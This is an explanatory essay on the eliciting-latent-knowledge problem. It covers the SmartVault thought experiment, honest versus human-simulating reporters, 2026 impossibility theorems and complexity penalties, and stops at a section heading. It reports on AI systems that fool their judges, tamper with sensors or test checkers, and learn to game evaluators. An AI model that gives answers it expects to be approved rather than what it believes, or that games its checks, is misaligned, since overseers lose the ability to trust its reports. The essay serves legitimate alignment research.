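# Eliciting latent knowledge from AI models and human experts, and what it means for communicating AI risk

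## The problem of getting an honest report from a source that knows more than you

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report honestly what it believes, including on matters that the person asking cannot check. The knowledge is "latent" because that person cannot observe it directly. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to keep very capable AI systems acting as people intend. They thought the problem was central to that work.

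Researchers still use the 2021 report's vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way of training models for stricter oversight than their developers can yet provide, takes its account of the problem from that report. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats ELK as an objection to any argument that an AI system is safe because it is honest. If a model's statements need not match its beliefs, a guarantee about the statements doesn't establish what the model knows.

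A similar difficulty arises with people. An official who reads a report on AI risk usually knows less than the specialists who wrote it, and cannot tell from the text what knowledge they left out or which of their beliefs they toned down. The two cases are only partly alike, and the differences are easier to see once the AI version is clear.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use a toy example called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators (moving parts that a computer can operate). The owner can't combine them well enough to stop a clever thief, and so builds an AI to do it.

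The core of this AI is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. Developers train the predictor by adjusting its internal numbers over many examples until its forecasts closely match what the camera went on to show. People then watch forecasts and judge whether each outcome looks good, and a second model learns to predict those judgments. The system searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast footage people would be predicted to approve of, and carries it out.

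The search selects action sequences by how good the resulting footage looks. Some sequences keep the diamond on its pedestal. Others let a thief swap it for a convincing fake, or feed the camera a false picture, and the footage looks just as good. The search therefore doesn't favor sequences that protect the real diamond, and the human judges can't catch the difference by studying the plans, which are too complicated for them to follow.

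The owner could install more cameras, which Christiano and colleagues think is sensible but do not want to rely on. More cameras may stop helping once the AI's plans become sophisticated enough, and an owner who must keep adding sensors to guard the diamond against the vault's own AI is already in a bad position. Sending someone in to look has the same problem, because a human inspector is one more sensor. In the worst case, the AI incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

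The alternative is to use what the predictor must already have worked out. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a thief has tampered with the camera, it could hardly have done so unless something in its calculations kept track of the tampering. In that sense the predictor "knows" the diamond is gone, even though the forecast footage doesn't show this. If the owner could get an honest answer to the simple question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

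A model can know more than its questioner even when both receive the same sensor data. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that navigates with a camera and LiDAR, which measures distances by laser, and streams both feeds to a human operator. The operator cannot interpret the LiDAR points, but the AI may infer from them the shape and distance of the objects ahead. The original report never specified from whom the knowledge is latent. Friedl and colleagues take it to be latent from the questioner, whether or not the model observes the fact directly.

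### Two reporters that agree until it matters

To question the predictor, developers need a reporter, which is a part of the model, or a second model, trained to answer questions about what the predictor knows. In the SmartVault, the reporter is an extra output attached to the predictor so that it can use the predictor's internal computations. Developers add it by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples. The natural examples are questions whose answers people are sure of. For instance, a weak AI might run the vault for a while and make attempts at tampering so clumsy that any viewer would notice. Developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer these easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

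It might. The trouble is that at least two quite different reporters would pass this training.

The direct translator answers from what the predictor believes. Suppose the predictor represents the world as a list of positions in space and what occupies each one, while people think in categories such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position in the list and gives the human category it falls under. It doesn't need to consider how the scene will look on camera.

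The human simulator answers with what a human judge would conclude from the visible evidence. It takes from the predictor only the footage and the action sequence, works out what a person would infer from them, and reports that. Put the same question, "Is the diamond in the room?", to both:

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
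| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief swaps in a fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

Only the skilled theft separates them, and it is the case that people cannot label. Leave it out of the training examples and the two reporters get identical scores, so nothing in the scores decides which one the training will produce. Put it in, with a label from somebody whom the fake has taken in, and the label says "Yes". Training then actively favours the human simulator. (Friedl and colleagues turn this worry into a proof about a broad class of training methods.)

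The human simulator doesn't have to want to deceive anyone. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies*, a retelling of the 2021 report as a fable, illustrates this. King Croesus trains the three-headed dog Cerberus to guard a cave of gold, with one head predicting events and another answering the king's questions. He rewards correct answers with cookies. A magpie ends up hidden under the gold, where the king's map doesn't show it, and the answering head writes that the bird is outside. The dog cares only about cookies, not about helping the magpies, and it has always earned cookies by writing what Croesus would have written.

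Translation can also be much harder than looking up a position in a list. In the fable, Cerberus might understand the cave as interacting smells, and answering "Is the gold real?" from them would take a long computation. ARC uses the term "ontology mismatch" for cases where a model's concepts do not correspond simply to human ones. Christiano and colleagues worry more about models whose internal structure is messy and impossible to describe in human terms than about tidy examples, such as a model that represents atoms where people think in objects.

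A language model's answers can also differ from its beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short project description from the AI research group EleutherAI, observes that people usually try to find out what a model thinks by asking it, and explains why this can fail. A language model first learns to continue human text, and people often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always true.

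Smith and Chughtai (2025) report a common argument among safety researchers that a sufficiently capable schemer would behave almost exactly like an honest model, so detecting it may require examining the model's internals. Such methods use the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one piece of information from those numbers, such as whether the model takes a statement to be true. Probing has had some success in finding truth-related patterns, but it does not solve the two-reporter problem. Christiano and colleagues point out that someone looking for the part of a network that represents "there is a diamond" could instead find the part that represents "a human thinks there is a diamond".

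### What counts as a clear failure

Plenty of wrong answers have nothing to do with ELK. The model may not have understood the question, or may not have known. To show that a training method fails, Christiano and colleagues require an example that meets three conditions:

1. The model understands the question. It is enough that the model can predict how people would answer more or less any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
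2. Its answer is unambiguously wrong. The question concerns something concrete, and the situation is a central case of the thing in question, well away from the borderline.
3. It knows that the answer is wrong. The best sign of this is a model that correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place.

The swapped diamond meets all three conditions. A model that can discuss diamonds and rooms understands the question, the diamond has left the building, and the predictor forecast the footage correctly because it took the fake into account. The case is less clear if a thief replaces the diamond atom by atom with new carbon over many years. Whether that is theft depends on how we use the word, so a model that gets it "wrong" has not clearly hidden anything.

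Some questions are only partly open to dispute. Suppose somebody replaces a chair with an identical copy, piece by piece, between 7:05 and 7:06. People can argue over whether it is the same chair, but a reporter is wrong on any view if it answers that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal definition of "knowing". They argue that they can do without one for now, because the methods they examined fail in cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. They deliberately set a low bar, requiring only that the model avoid giving an answer it plainly knows to be worse than another. It does not have to teach people new science or describe events for which people have no concepts, and it may attribute such events to chance. None of the training strategies in their report could guarantee even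 this standard in the worst case.

### Honest but wrong

Honesty is saying what one believes, while truthfulness is saying what is true. Friedl and colleagues illustrate the difference with a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. The linesmen are right 99% of the time. If they err and the referee passes on their call, the referee has been honest but has said something false, even though no referee in that position could have done better.

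They also put the distinction in symbols. Let *Y* be the fact in question, *y* the answer, and *o* everything the speaker has observed. The answer is truthful if *Y* = *y*. It is honest if, by the speaker's own probabilities, no other value is more likely:

P(*Y* = *y* | *o*) ≥ P(*Y* = *y′* | *o*) for every alternative *y′*.

Honesty is hard to reward because it depends on what the speaker believes, whereas truthfulness depends on the facts. The developer of an AI model can check some facts but usually cannot directly see the model's beliefs.

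A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition and leaves motive aside. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) also requires that the speaker intend the listener to believe the statement. Under either definition, a model that sincerely repeats a misconception is inaccurate but not lying.

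Ren and colleagues tested models separately for accuracy, by comparing their beliefs with the facts, and for honesty, by checking whether they would contradict those beliefs under pressure. Across 27 models, those built with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, less honest (−0.60). These were the models of early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about any particular later model. They do show that a high score for factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty, although developers have sometimes presented such scores as measures of honesty.

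### The official and the specialists

The 2021 report is about AI models and does not compare them with policy experts, so that comparison needs its own justification.

An official deciding whether a new kind of AI system needs a licence may have to rely on a long document by specialists. Such documents are common. For example, *International AI safety report 2026*, a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one that independent experts wrote to inform policymaking. The official can read every word of such a document and still miss much of what its authors know or believe, for at least three kinds of reason.

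Specialists sometimes have tacit knowledge, which they can use but cannot readily put into words. Someone who has tested many AI systems may sense that a result looks wrong well before they can say why, and that sense rarely makes it into a report. Drawing out tacit knowledge is an established line of research. *Eliciting knowledge from experts*, a review of the methods, traces them to fields as different as decision research and the building of expert systems, which are programs that imitate a specialist's judgment.

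Sometimes experts can say what they know but withhold it or soften it. A frank estimate may embarrass their employer, or put them at odds with colleagues or the official who commissioned the work.

Sometimes information is missing because nobody asked for it or an editor removed it. The international report makes no specific policy recommendations. That is a reasonable limit, and nobody is hiding anything, but an official who reads the report still won't learn what its authors would do in the official's place.

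People come closest to the human simulator when they hold back, and economists described the mechanism long before anyone applied it to AI. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms in which supervisors judge workers' performance subjectively, and showed that these workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion. *Why Yes Men*, an essay on that paper, gives the basic model. A boss wants to know a number *X* and has a rough estimate of it, *B*. An employee can work to get a better estimate, *S*. If nobody will ever learn the true value of *X*, the boss can only reward the employee for how close *S* comes to *B*.

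Suppose the employee loses pay in proportion to the square of the gap between *S* and *B*. If the two estimates have independent errors that average out to zero, the expected loss is proportional to the variance of the employee's error plus the variance of the boss's. The employee can reduce only the first of these, by working harder on *X*, which is what the boss wants. But an employee who finds out *B* can report it and lose nothing, while one who knows the right answer still expects to lose pay because of the boss's error. The SmartVault has the same problem, with a human judge in place of the boss and a reporter in place of the employee.

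A boss should therefore not reveal *B* until the estimates are in. Real bosses often reveal it earlier, and *Why Yes Men* suggests this is because their own bosses judge them partly by whether their staff agree with them. *Sunflower Management and Capital Budgeting* reaches a similar conclusion through a different argument. When superiors cannot separate their view of an idea from their view of the person who assessed it, the assessor tends to set aside private information and try to confirm what the superior already believed.

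These theoretical models show that the incentive exists, but not how many specialists give in to it. One reader of *Why Yes Men* replied that disagreeing with management was more fashionable where they had worked, and thought this might be common in engineering. That seems quite possible for AI researchers too.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Questioning an AI model resembles questioning a human expert in that the questioner cannot check the answer and the source is rewarded for the questioner's approval. The two cases differ in many other ways, some of which help the person questioning a human and some the person questioning a machine.

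People share most of our concepts. *Croesus, Cerberus, and the magpies* begins with the king's human mercenaries, who might well lie to him, and then notes how much he can still take for granted with them: the unspoken conventions of language, some common values, and similar needs. A specialist who says "the diamond is gone" means what the official would mean by it. With a model, that shared meaning has to be established as well. Tacit knowledge weakens this contrast a little, and machines may have something like it (*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* allows that a model could hold beliefs it has no way to express as statements). But a specialist who struggles to find the words still shares a language with the listener.

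Colleagues and officials can also judge specialists by their track records. These records are of limited help because they cover only the questions that somebody eventually managed to check, and a human simulator would do well on those too.

An official can promise a specialist anonymity, which removes much of the penalty for candour. Nobody can yet make an equivalent promise that a model would have good reason to believe. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* proposes that AI companies list the situations in which honest negotiation with a model would be valuable, and bar their employees from deceiving models about those situations.

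Researchers can, however, study a model in ways that nobody could study a human specialist. They can put the same question to a thousand copies of it, with no copy seeing the others' answers. They can run the predictor on two nearly identical scenes, one with visible tampering and one with hidden tampering, and check whether the reporter reports only the visible kind. They can also read the model's activations.

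The remedies differ as well. An official who wants candour from a specialist has to take the specialist's wishes as given and arrange matters so that honesty serves those wishes. Friedl and colleagues cite the Vickrey auction, in which the highest sealed bid wins but the winner pays only the second-highest price, so each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. The auction works because the auctioneer hands over the object. Training, by contrast, shapes what a model is disposed to do, and the honesty has to last after training ends, when a user asks a question and no reward follows either way. A payment scheme that gets a forecaster to tell the truth would therefore not, by itself, solve ELK.

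## Why rewarding correct answers does not guarantee honest ones

The obvious first approach is to train a reporter on easy questions and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that this would work, because the predictor already has to understand the scene, and translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer questions about it. But they wanted an argument that training would produce an honest reporter, and the training scores don't provide one.

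### A tie at 1,000 points

Suppose developers train a reporter on 1,000 scenes from the SmartVault, each with the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and a correct label. The direct translator gets all 1,000 right. So does the human simulator, because a person watching would reach the right conclusion in every one of these scenes.

Now suppose that people mislabelled 10 of the scenes in a predictable way, perhaps because a certain glare on the lens always makes an empty pedestal look occupied. The human simulator predicts what viewers would say, so it reproduces all 10 mistakes and still scores 1,000. The direct translator scores 990. Developers who keep the higher-scoring reporter will discard the honest one.

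Then the vault goes into use, and its AI considers 100 plans, 5 of which involve tampering that no viewer could detect.

| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Score on 1,000 correctly labelled scenes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Score when 10 labels contain predictable mistakes | 990 | 1,000 |
| Undetectable tampering reported, out of 5 cases | 5 | 0 |

Even with only five bad plans in 100, the vault may well choose one of them, because it picks the plan with the best-looking footage rather than a random one. Christiano pointed out in an earlier essay, *My research methodology*, that a faked scene can look much better than anything that could really happen.

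The mistakes cause this problem only if they are predictable. If the ten wrong labels were random slips, neither reporter could anticipate them, and both would score about 990. Friedl and colleagues likewise distinguish systematic mistakes, which a model can learn, from noisy ones, which it can't.

Models do learn a judge's predictable mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), researchers trained a language model to solve reasoning problems and based its reward on an evaluator model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy rose at first, but with enough further training it fell sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had found ways to get a "Yes" from the evaluator for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers to 1% of the problems prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for tasks where true answers exist, but the vault's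 owner has none for the thefts that matter most.

*Countdown-Code* is a test environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its solution. Models learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contained tampering. Those examples were demonstrations of cheating, not honest labelling errors, so they are only loosely comparable to the ten bad labels.

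Christiano and colleagues nevertheless spend little time on labelling errors, because they see many ways to reduce them. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident that another is better. They could train an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong. They could also find the few examples that push the reporter towards simulating people, then relabel or drop them. A training method that reliably found the direct translator from perfect labels would probably still find it if a few labels were wrong. The harder problem is the tie in the top row of the table, which remains even when nobody makes mistakes.

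### The builder and the breaker

Christiano and colleagues look for a way to break the tie by playing a game with two roles. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker invents a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may then press for details and try to show that the breaker's story contradicts itself. The breaker needs a new story if the builder succeeds, and otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

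The breaker can rule out a strategy with one coherent story of how it fails, without showing that the failure is likely. The game can end with a strategy that nobody can break on paper, which is then ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every strategy anyone can think of. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, a later commentary, describes this as more or less the ordinary method of philosophy and suggests viewing the players as cooperating, since both want to find something that works.

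In the main test case, the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows. An arrow from A to B means that B depends on A, and the network specifies the probability of each value of B given the values of all the variables that point to it. Some variables might be high-level ("Is the diamond in the room?") and others low-level (the voltage on a particular wire). To make a forecast, the predictor takes the footage so far and the planned actions as fixed and computes the probabilities of everything else, including the footage to come. Any tampering it predicts must show up somewhere in those probabilities.

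The human judges in this test case also reason with a Bayes net, but a different one. A judge sees the actions and all the footage, infers the values of the other variables, and uses the relevant ones to answer questions. The direct translator fills in the judge's network with what the judge *should* believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the judge *would* believe after seeing the footage and the actions.

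Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that no real neural network is one large Bayes net, but they argue that a strategy meant to work for any predictor must also work for a simple one. Christiano adds in *My research methodology* that he has not seen any alignment scheme that relies on the model being complicated. This reasoning seems right for cases like this one, where an honest reporter clearly could exist and the only question is whether training would find it.

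They also worked through one example in enough detail to write it as code. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. People see only the total number of live cells in each large block, and explain the changing totals in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. When asked where that object is, a direct translator looks for the pattern of cells that makes it up. A human simulator computes the totals and infers what a person would infer from them. The two can disagree, and it is clear, even without a theory of knowledge, that the direct translator is the one that has answered the question.

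### Three attempts at better data

The human simulator passes the original training because every label reflects what a viewer would conclude. The builder therefore tries to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewers. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the footage. Suppose the camera software has 100 weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. A viewer thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, checks them, and sees nothing wrong. The operator labels the diamond as gone. A reporter that simulates the viewer gets this wrong, so the direct translator scores better.

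The breaker answers with a more diligent simulator, which works out what a person would conclude after checking all 100 weaknesses. This reporter finds the operator's trick because it was a human idea that the operator could have explained to the viewer. Checking every human idea perfectly would take impossibly long, but the reporter only needs to spot whatever the predictor spotted, because if the predictor missed the trick, the direct translator will get that scene wrong too. The two reporters therefore score equally again. Later the vault's AI exploits something that no human has in mind, such as an obscure physical effect in transistors that corrupts the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. The direct translator reports the tampering, but the diligent simulator doesn't.

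If the problem is that people don't understand enough, AI might help them understand more. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this safely. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a judge. Other schemes break a hard question into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that some such scheme works perfectly and that the AI assistants honestly explain everything they can. With this help, a human operator could devise and correctly label tricks that no unaided person would have understood.

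The breaker's reply this time is about the resources required. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains the predictor, keeps anything that improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone could explain it. Human knowledge grows by steps that people can follow, even when AI does much of the work. There is no particular reason to expect both routes to need the same resources to reach the same knowledge. Christiano and colleagues compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. Training the model that explains might take far more resources.

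*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* requires a solution to use only a little more computation than training the original system, because developers would otherwise be tempted to do without it. Within that limit, the assistants may never teach people everything that the predictor has learned. The bad reporter is now one that simulates a human who is as well informed as the limit allows.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which studies training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, gives a small example of how hard it can be to bring a judge's understanding up to the model's. In a side experiment, the researchers used the true answers to train a critic of another model's solutions. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but progress was slow when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict.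 Persuading the judge was a separate and harder task than telling right solutions from wrong ones.

The third attempt, a proposal called imitative generalization, is to give people the results of gradient descent directly, because gradient descent may be the better learner. Developers search over possible changes to a person's model of the world for the one that would let that person, with AI assistance, forecast the footage best. The person adopts the improved model and uses it to operate the vault and label what happened. If all goes well, people learn the odd fact about transistors and keep their old ideas of diamonds and robbers.

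But the model that forecasts best may not represent diamonds or robbers, which is the ontology mismatch introduced earlier. A person who adopted such a model could forecast every pixel and still not know how to answer "Is the diamond in the room?" Outside physics, an AI might similarly forecast social trends from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual person wants. A model might also keep a variable labelled "diamond" but change what that variable stands for, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

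An earlier version of this counterexample, in *My research methodology*, shows how the game works when the breaker makes a mistake. Christiano imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom and reads the camera's data directly from the simulated atoms. A statement about which atoms make up a diamond would make this model longer without improving its forecasts, so the search would leave it out. He then noticed that the story was impossible, because a computer can't simulate every atom of a world that contains that computer. He revised it so that the AI's model is simpler than atomic physics but just as unfamiliar to people, and concluded that something like this could happen.

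Even here, people could make some progress. Christiano and colleagues imagine that aliens who simulate our universe give us the code. Discovering the rules in that code ourselves might have taken tens of thousands of years, but if we had the code and could watch ourselves in the simulation, we might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once somebody found it. However, they could not say how people would recognise it for an arbitrary model, and a naive search could turn up a human simulator again. They concluded that better data was not enough, and turned to penalties on how a reporter computes its answers.

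### The 2026 theorems

The builder-and-breaker game deals with one strategy at a time. In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues tried to draw conclusions about a whole class of strategies using causal influence diagrams. These are Bayes nets with two extra kinds of variable, one for an agent's decisions and one for its reward. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it decides.

The running example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine affects these measurements, and the AI bases its answer on them, so the causal diagram has arrows from sunshine to each measurement and from the measurements to the answer. The developers have the same reports and no direct record of sunshine, so no arrow can run from sunshine to the reward. They can reward a correct answer about rainfall by checking the report, but to reward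 a correct answer about sunshine, they would have to rely on somebody's guess.

In this framework, an agent is a rule for how to behave in every set of conditions it might meet. It is *robustly capable* if its behaviour earns the highest expected reward in all of them. For example, if the reward depends on the real weather and the wind gauge jams at "no wind", a robustly capable agent stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other instruments.

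Friedl and colleagues use two diagrams, one for how the world works and one for how the agent believes it works. Their definition of honesty, given in the previous section, uses the probabilities in the agent's own diagram. By that definition, an agent that thinks there is a 60% chance the sun is shining is honest if it says "The sun is shining", even if it doesn't mention the 40% chance that it isn't.

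Under Theorem 4.1, honest and truthful answers coincide if the agent's observations settle the question and the agent is capable enough to use them. The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, who also co-wrote this paper. That theorem shows, roughly, that an agent can keep earning close to the best possible reward under changing conditions only if its picture of the world is nearly correct. If its reward falls short of the best possible by at most δ, its probabilities are wrong by at most *c*δ, for some constant *c*. When the observations settle the question, the true answer has probability 1, so the agent gives it a probability of at least 1 − *c*δ. If *c*δ is below one half, the agent considers the true answer the most likely, so its honest answer is also truthful.

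Both conditions matter. The first is demanding because it rules out every question on which the evidence leaves real doubt, so the football referee with fallible linesmen can't meet it. Another referee has perfect linesmen but ignores them because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes. He is honest, but he is wrong because he has a bad model of the world.

If an infallible video review checked every call, even a referee with imperfect information would do best by making the call that seemed most likely. Similarly, rewarding correct answers in training would encourage honesty if the checker were never wrong, but it may not when the checker can make mistakes.

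Theorem 5.1 covers a checker who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about what the checker will say. The reward depends on matching the checker, so the agent with the highest expected reward gives the answer it expects from the checker, even though it believes that answer is false. Every robustly capable agent is therefore dishonest. Friedl and colleagues call such an agent an evaluation simulator, since the checker may be a machine. The table shows this case in the row where the simulator scores 1,000 and the translator 990.

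If the checker makes even one mistake that the agent can learn, the agent counts as dishonest under the theorem, because the definition requires every answer to be honest. The proof establishes what the agent says about the scenes where the checker errs, but it does not show that the agent would hide a theft in unfamiliar conditions.

Theorem 5.2 assumes a checker that is right about everything in training but would be wrong under some conditions that training leaves out. In training, the goals "give the most probable answer" and "give the answer the checker would give" therefore earn identical rewards. They lead to different answers only under the conditions left out. If the training method doesn't favor any of the agents that do equally well in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator, which has the second goal.

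Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. By this definition, developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent if the method is indifferent between it and a dishonest one. The theorem proves that if the checker is fallible somewhere, the method is always indifferent between the honest agent and a capable agent with the wrong goal. It gives no probability that training will produce that second agent, so the result is weaker than the title, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, suggests.

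Both theorems also assume that the agent's diagram and the true one contain the same variables, and that every question picks out one of them. This makes the problem easier than it is in reality, because it rules out ontology mismatch. The assumption strengthens Theorem 5.2, since the risk remains even when the AI and its developers share all their concepts. But it limits Theorem 4.1, because if the AI has no concept that corresponds to "diamond", it isn't clear what its honest answer would be.

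### Real training has preferences

People who train neural networks agree that training favors some models over others. A large network could fit its training examples in countless ways, most of which would be useless on new inputs, yet trained networks usually handle new inputs well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues that the examples alone can't explain this, because a model could fit them and still do anything on inputs it hasn't seen, so the learner must have a bias of its own. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) surveys computer scientists' explanations and finds that they all appeal to a preference for simpler models among the many that fit perfectly.

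So the objection is sound, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply to a developer who knew that the preference favoured honesty. We need to know which reporter the preference favours.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to think about this. They treat training as a search for the shortest complete description of the data. A model's total cost is

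*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example needed to make up for its imperfect predictions. With little data, *L* dominates and simple models win. With a lot of data, accuracy wins.

They tested this on images of handwritten digits that also carried a colour, which was an easy but unreliable clue to the right answer, and a watermark, which was informative but took many bits to learn. As the amount of data changed, the trained networks relied on different features, in the order the formula predicts. A bias towards simplicity could hurt by making a network rely on the colour, or help by keeping it from memorising watermarks that would be uninformative in a new setting.

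The formula from Marty and colleagues can be applied to the example at the start of this section, although they did not study reporters. When all 1,000 labels are correct, both reporters predict them perfectly, so *D* is zero for each. The formula therefore selects the shorter reporter, and adding more examples of the same kind does not change this.

If 1% of the labels contain predictable mistakes, the human simulator still has a *D* of zero. The direct translator can't tell which labels will be wrong, so it needs about 0.08 extra bits per scene, or 81 bits over 1,000 scenes. If it is 1,000 bits shorter than the simulator, it wins despite its lower score, but only up to about 12,400 scenes. After that the simulator wins, so collecting more data of the same quality would make matters worse.

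This suggests why Theorem 5.1 need not describe every real training run. The theorem is about agents with the best possible score, and a process that trades some accuracy for simplicity may settle at 990. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found something similar when they analysed a small network that learns from a weaker network's faulty labels. When data were plentiful, the small network corrected the faults early in training, but training it for too long could undo some of the gain. Experiments with larger models partly agree. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students can surpass weak teachers but still trail models trained on true labels.

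None of this helps if the human simulator is the shorter of the two reporters. Simplicity then favours the simulator from the first training example onward, and labelling errors increase its advantage.

Perfect labels don't ensure that a model learns good habits. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout increased a model's tendency to game its tests even though every outcome in its training data was correctly labelled. The effect could appear even when the test problems came from the same distribution as the training problems. The setup was contrived. The researchers produced the effect deliberately through a form of context distillation, which generally means training a model to behave without a certain prompt as it behaved with it. In 32% of the training samples, the model's written reasoning stated an intention to pass the tests. Labels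 that grade only the outcome can't penalise that intention.

Theorem 5.2 doesn't cover a method that uses evidence from inside the model to tell the two reporters apart, or a developer who understands the biases of training well enough to rule out the simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, to provide feedback.

### Why hold out for the worst case?

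Christiano and colleagues insist on a strategy that works in the worst case, even though one that fails only in a strange hypothetical world might still work well in ours. They fear that a method that works for AI of roughly human ability could stop working soon after AI passes that level. The failure might be hard to study in advance, and if progress is fast, there may be little time to find a replacement. A method that works whatever the model learns would remove that worry.

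They also think the higher standard makes some of the research easier. Thinking of one story in which a strategy fails is much quicker than building the strategy and measuring how it behaves. Researchers can also work with simple imaginary models instead of waiting for real ones to become capable enough to show the problem.

Researchers risk adding unlikely threats until they are searching a small, peculiar corner of the possible solutions. The ideal strategies for that corner might be needlessly awkward for the AI systems people actually build. Christiano also thinks theory may not pay off, and in *My research methodology* he puts the chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, and that only experiments will matter, at perhaps 50%. In the 2021 report he gave about the same odds that a worst-case solution to ELK exists, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would change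 the whole picture. Four and a half years later, Friedl and colleagues offered no solution.

According to Christiano and colleagues, people who expect things to go well without a worst-case solution tend to hope for one of two things. The first is that training on easy questions will produce honest answers to hard ones. The second is that developers can get by with weaker AI, whose work people can check piece by piece, until that AI helps solve the problem. Researchers can test the first hope directly by setting up scenes in which they know the truth but a viewer would be fooled, keeping those scenes out of training, and checking whether the reporter's answers match the truth or what the viewer would believe.

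## Choosing the honest reporter by how it computes its answers

When two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can still try to tell them apart by how they arrive at those answers. Christiano and colleagues proposed doing this with a penalty. Ordinary training adjusts a reporter to minimise its loss, a number that rises when its answers disagree with the labels. With a penalty, training minimises

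total loss = answer loss + *λ* × penalty

where the penalty measures something about the reporter's workings, such as its size, and *λ* sets how much that counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss, so the one with the smaller penalty wins. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, since the penalty uses evidence from inside the model.

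The builder therefore needs a penalty that is always larger for the human simulator than for the honest reporter. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties and found a counterexample to each.

### Size and computing time

The human simulator must contain a model of how a person thinks about the vault, including the person's concepts, how they relate, and how to draw conclusions from footage. The direct translator only needs to locate each concept in the predictor, so a penalty on complexity should favour it. Developers could increase its advantage by training a separate reporter for a single question. A translator that only finds diamonds needs very few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of its model of the person to predict their answer.

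The counterexample is a very large predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human model, so it stays the same as the predictor becomes more sophisticated, while the translator may have to grow. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room, and the predictor models the room in terms of low-level physics. Every layer between "person" and the predictor's own variables (solid objects, molecules, atoms, fields) makes the translation longer. If the simulator takes 1,000 units to describe and the translator takes 200 plus 300 for each layer, the translator is smaller with two layers (800 units) but larger with three (1,100). Christiano and colleagues admit that the physics example is unrealistic and that the layers can't go on forever, but they find it plausible that translation is already complicated for existing networks.

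A penalty on computing time has a similar appeal. The simulator must work through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator looks up what the predictor has already computed. The lookup could also be slow in a predictor with 10<sup>13</sup> variables, because almost any question might involve a great many of them. Still, the translator can reuse the predictor's computation, and this advantage might last as predictors grow.

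The translator's advantage disappears if people's questions are easy to reason about in the human model, because the simulator's computation then stays small while the translator's keeps growing. Harder training questions would help only if the translator could answer them with less computation than the simulator. An encrypted message, for example, is extremely hard to read, but it could be equally hard for both reporters. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a clever set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage.

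### The robber who tampers first

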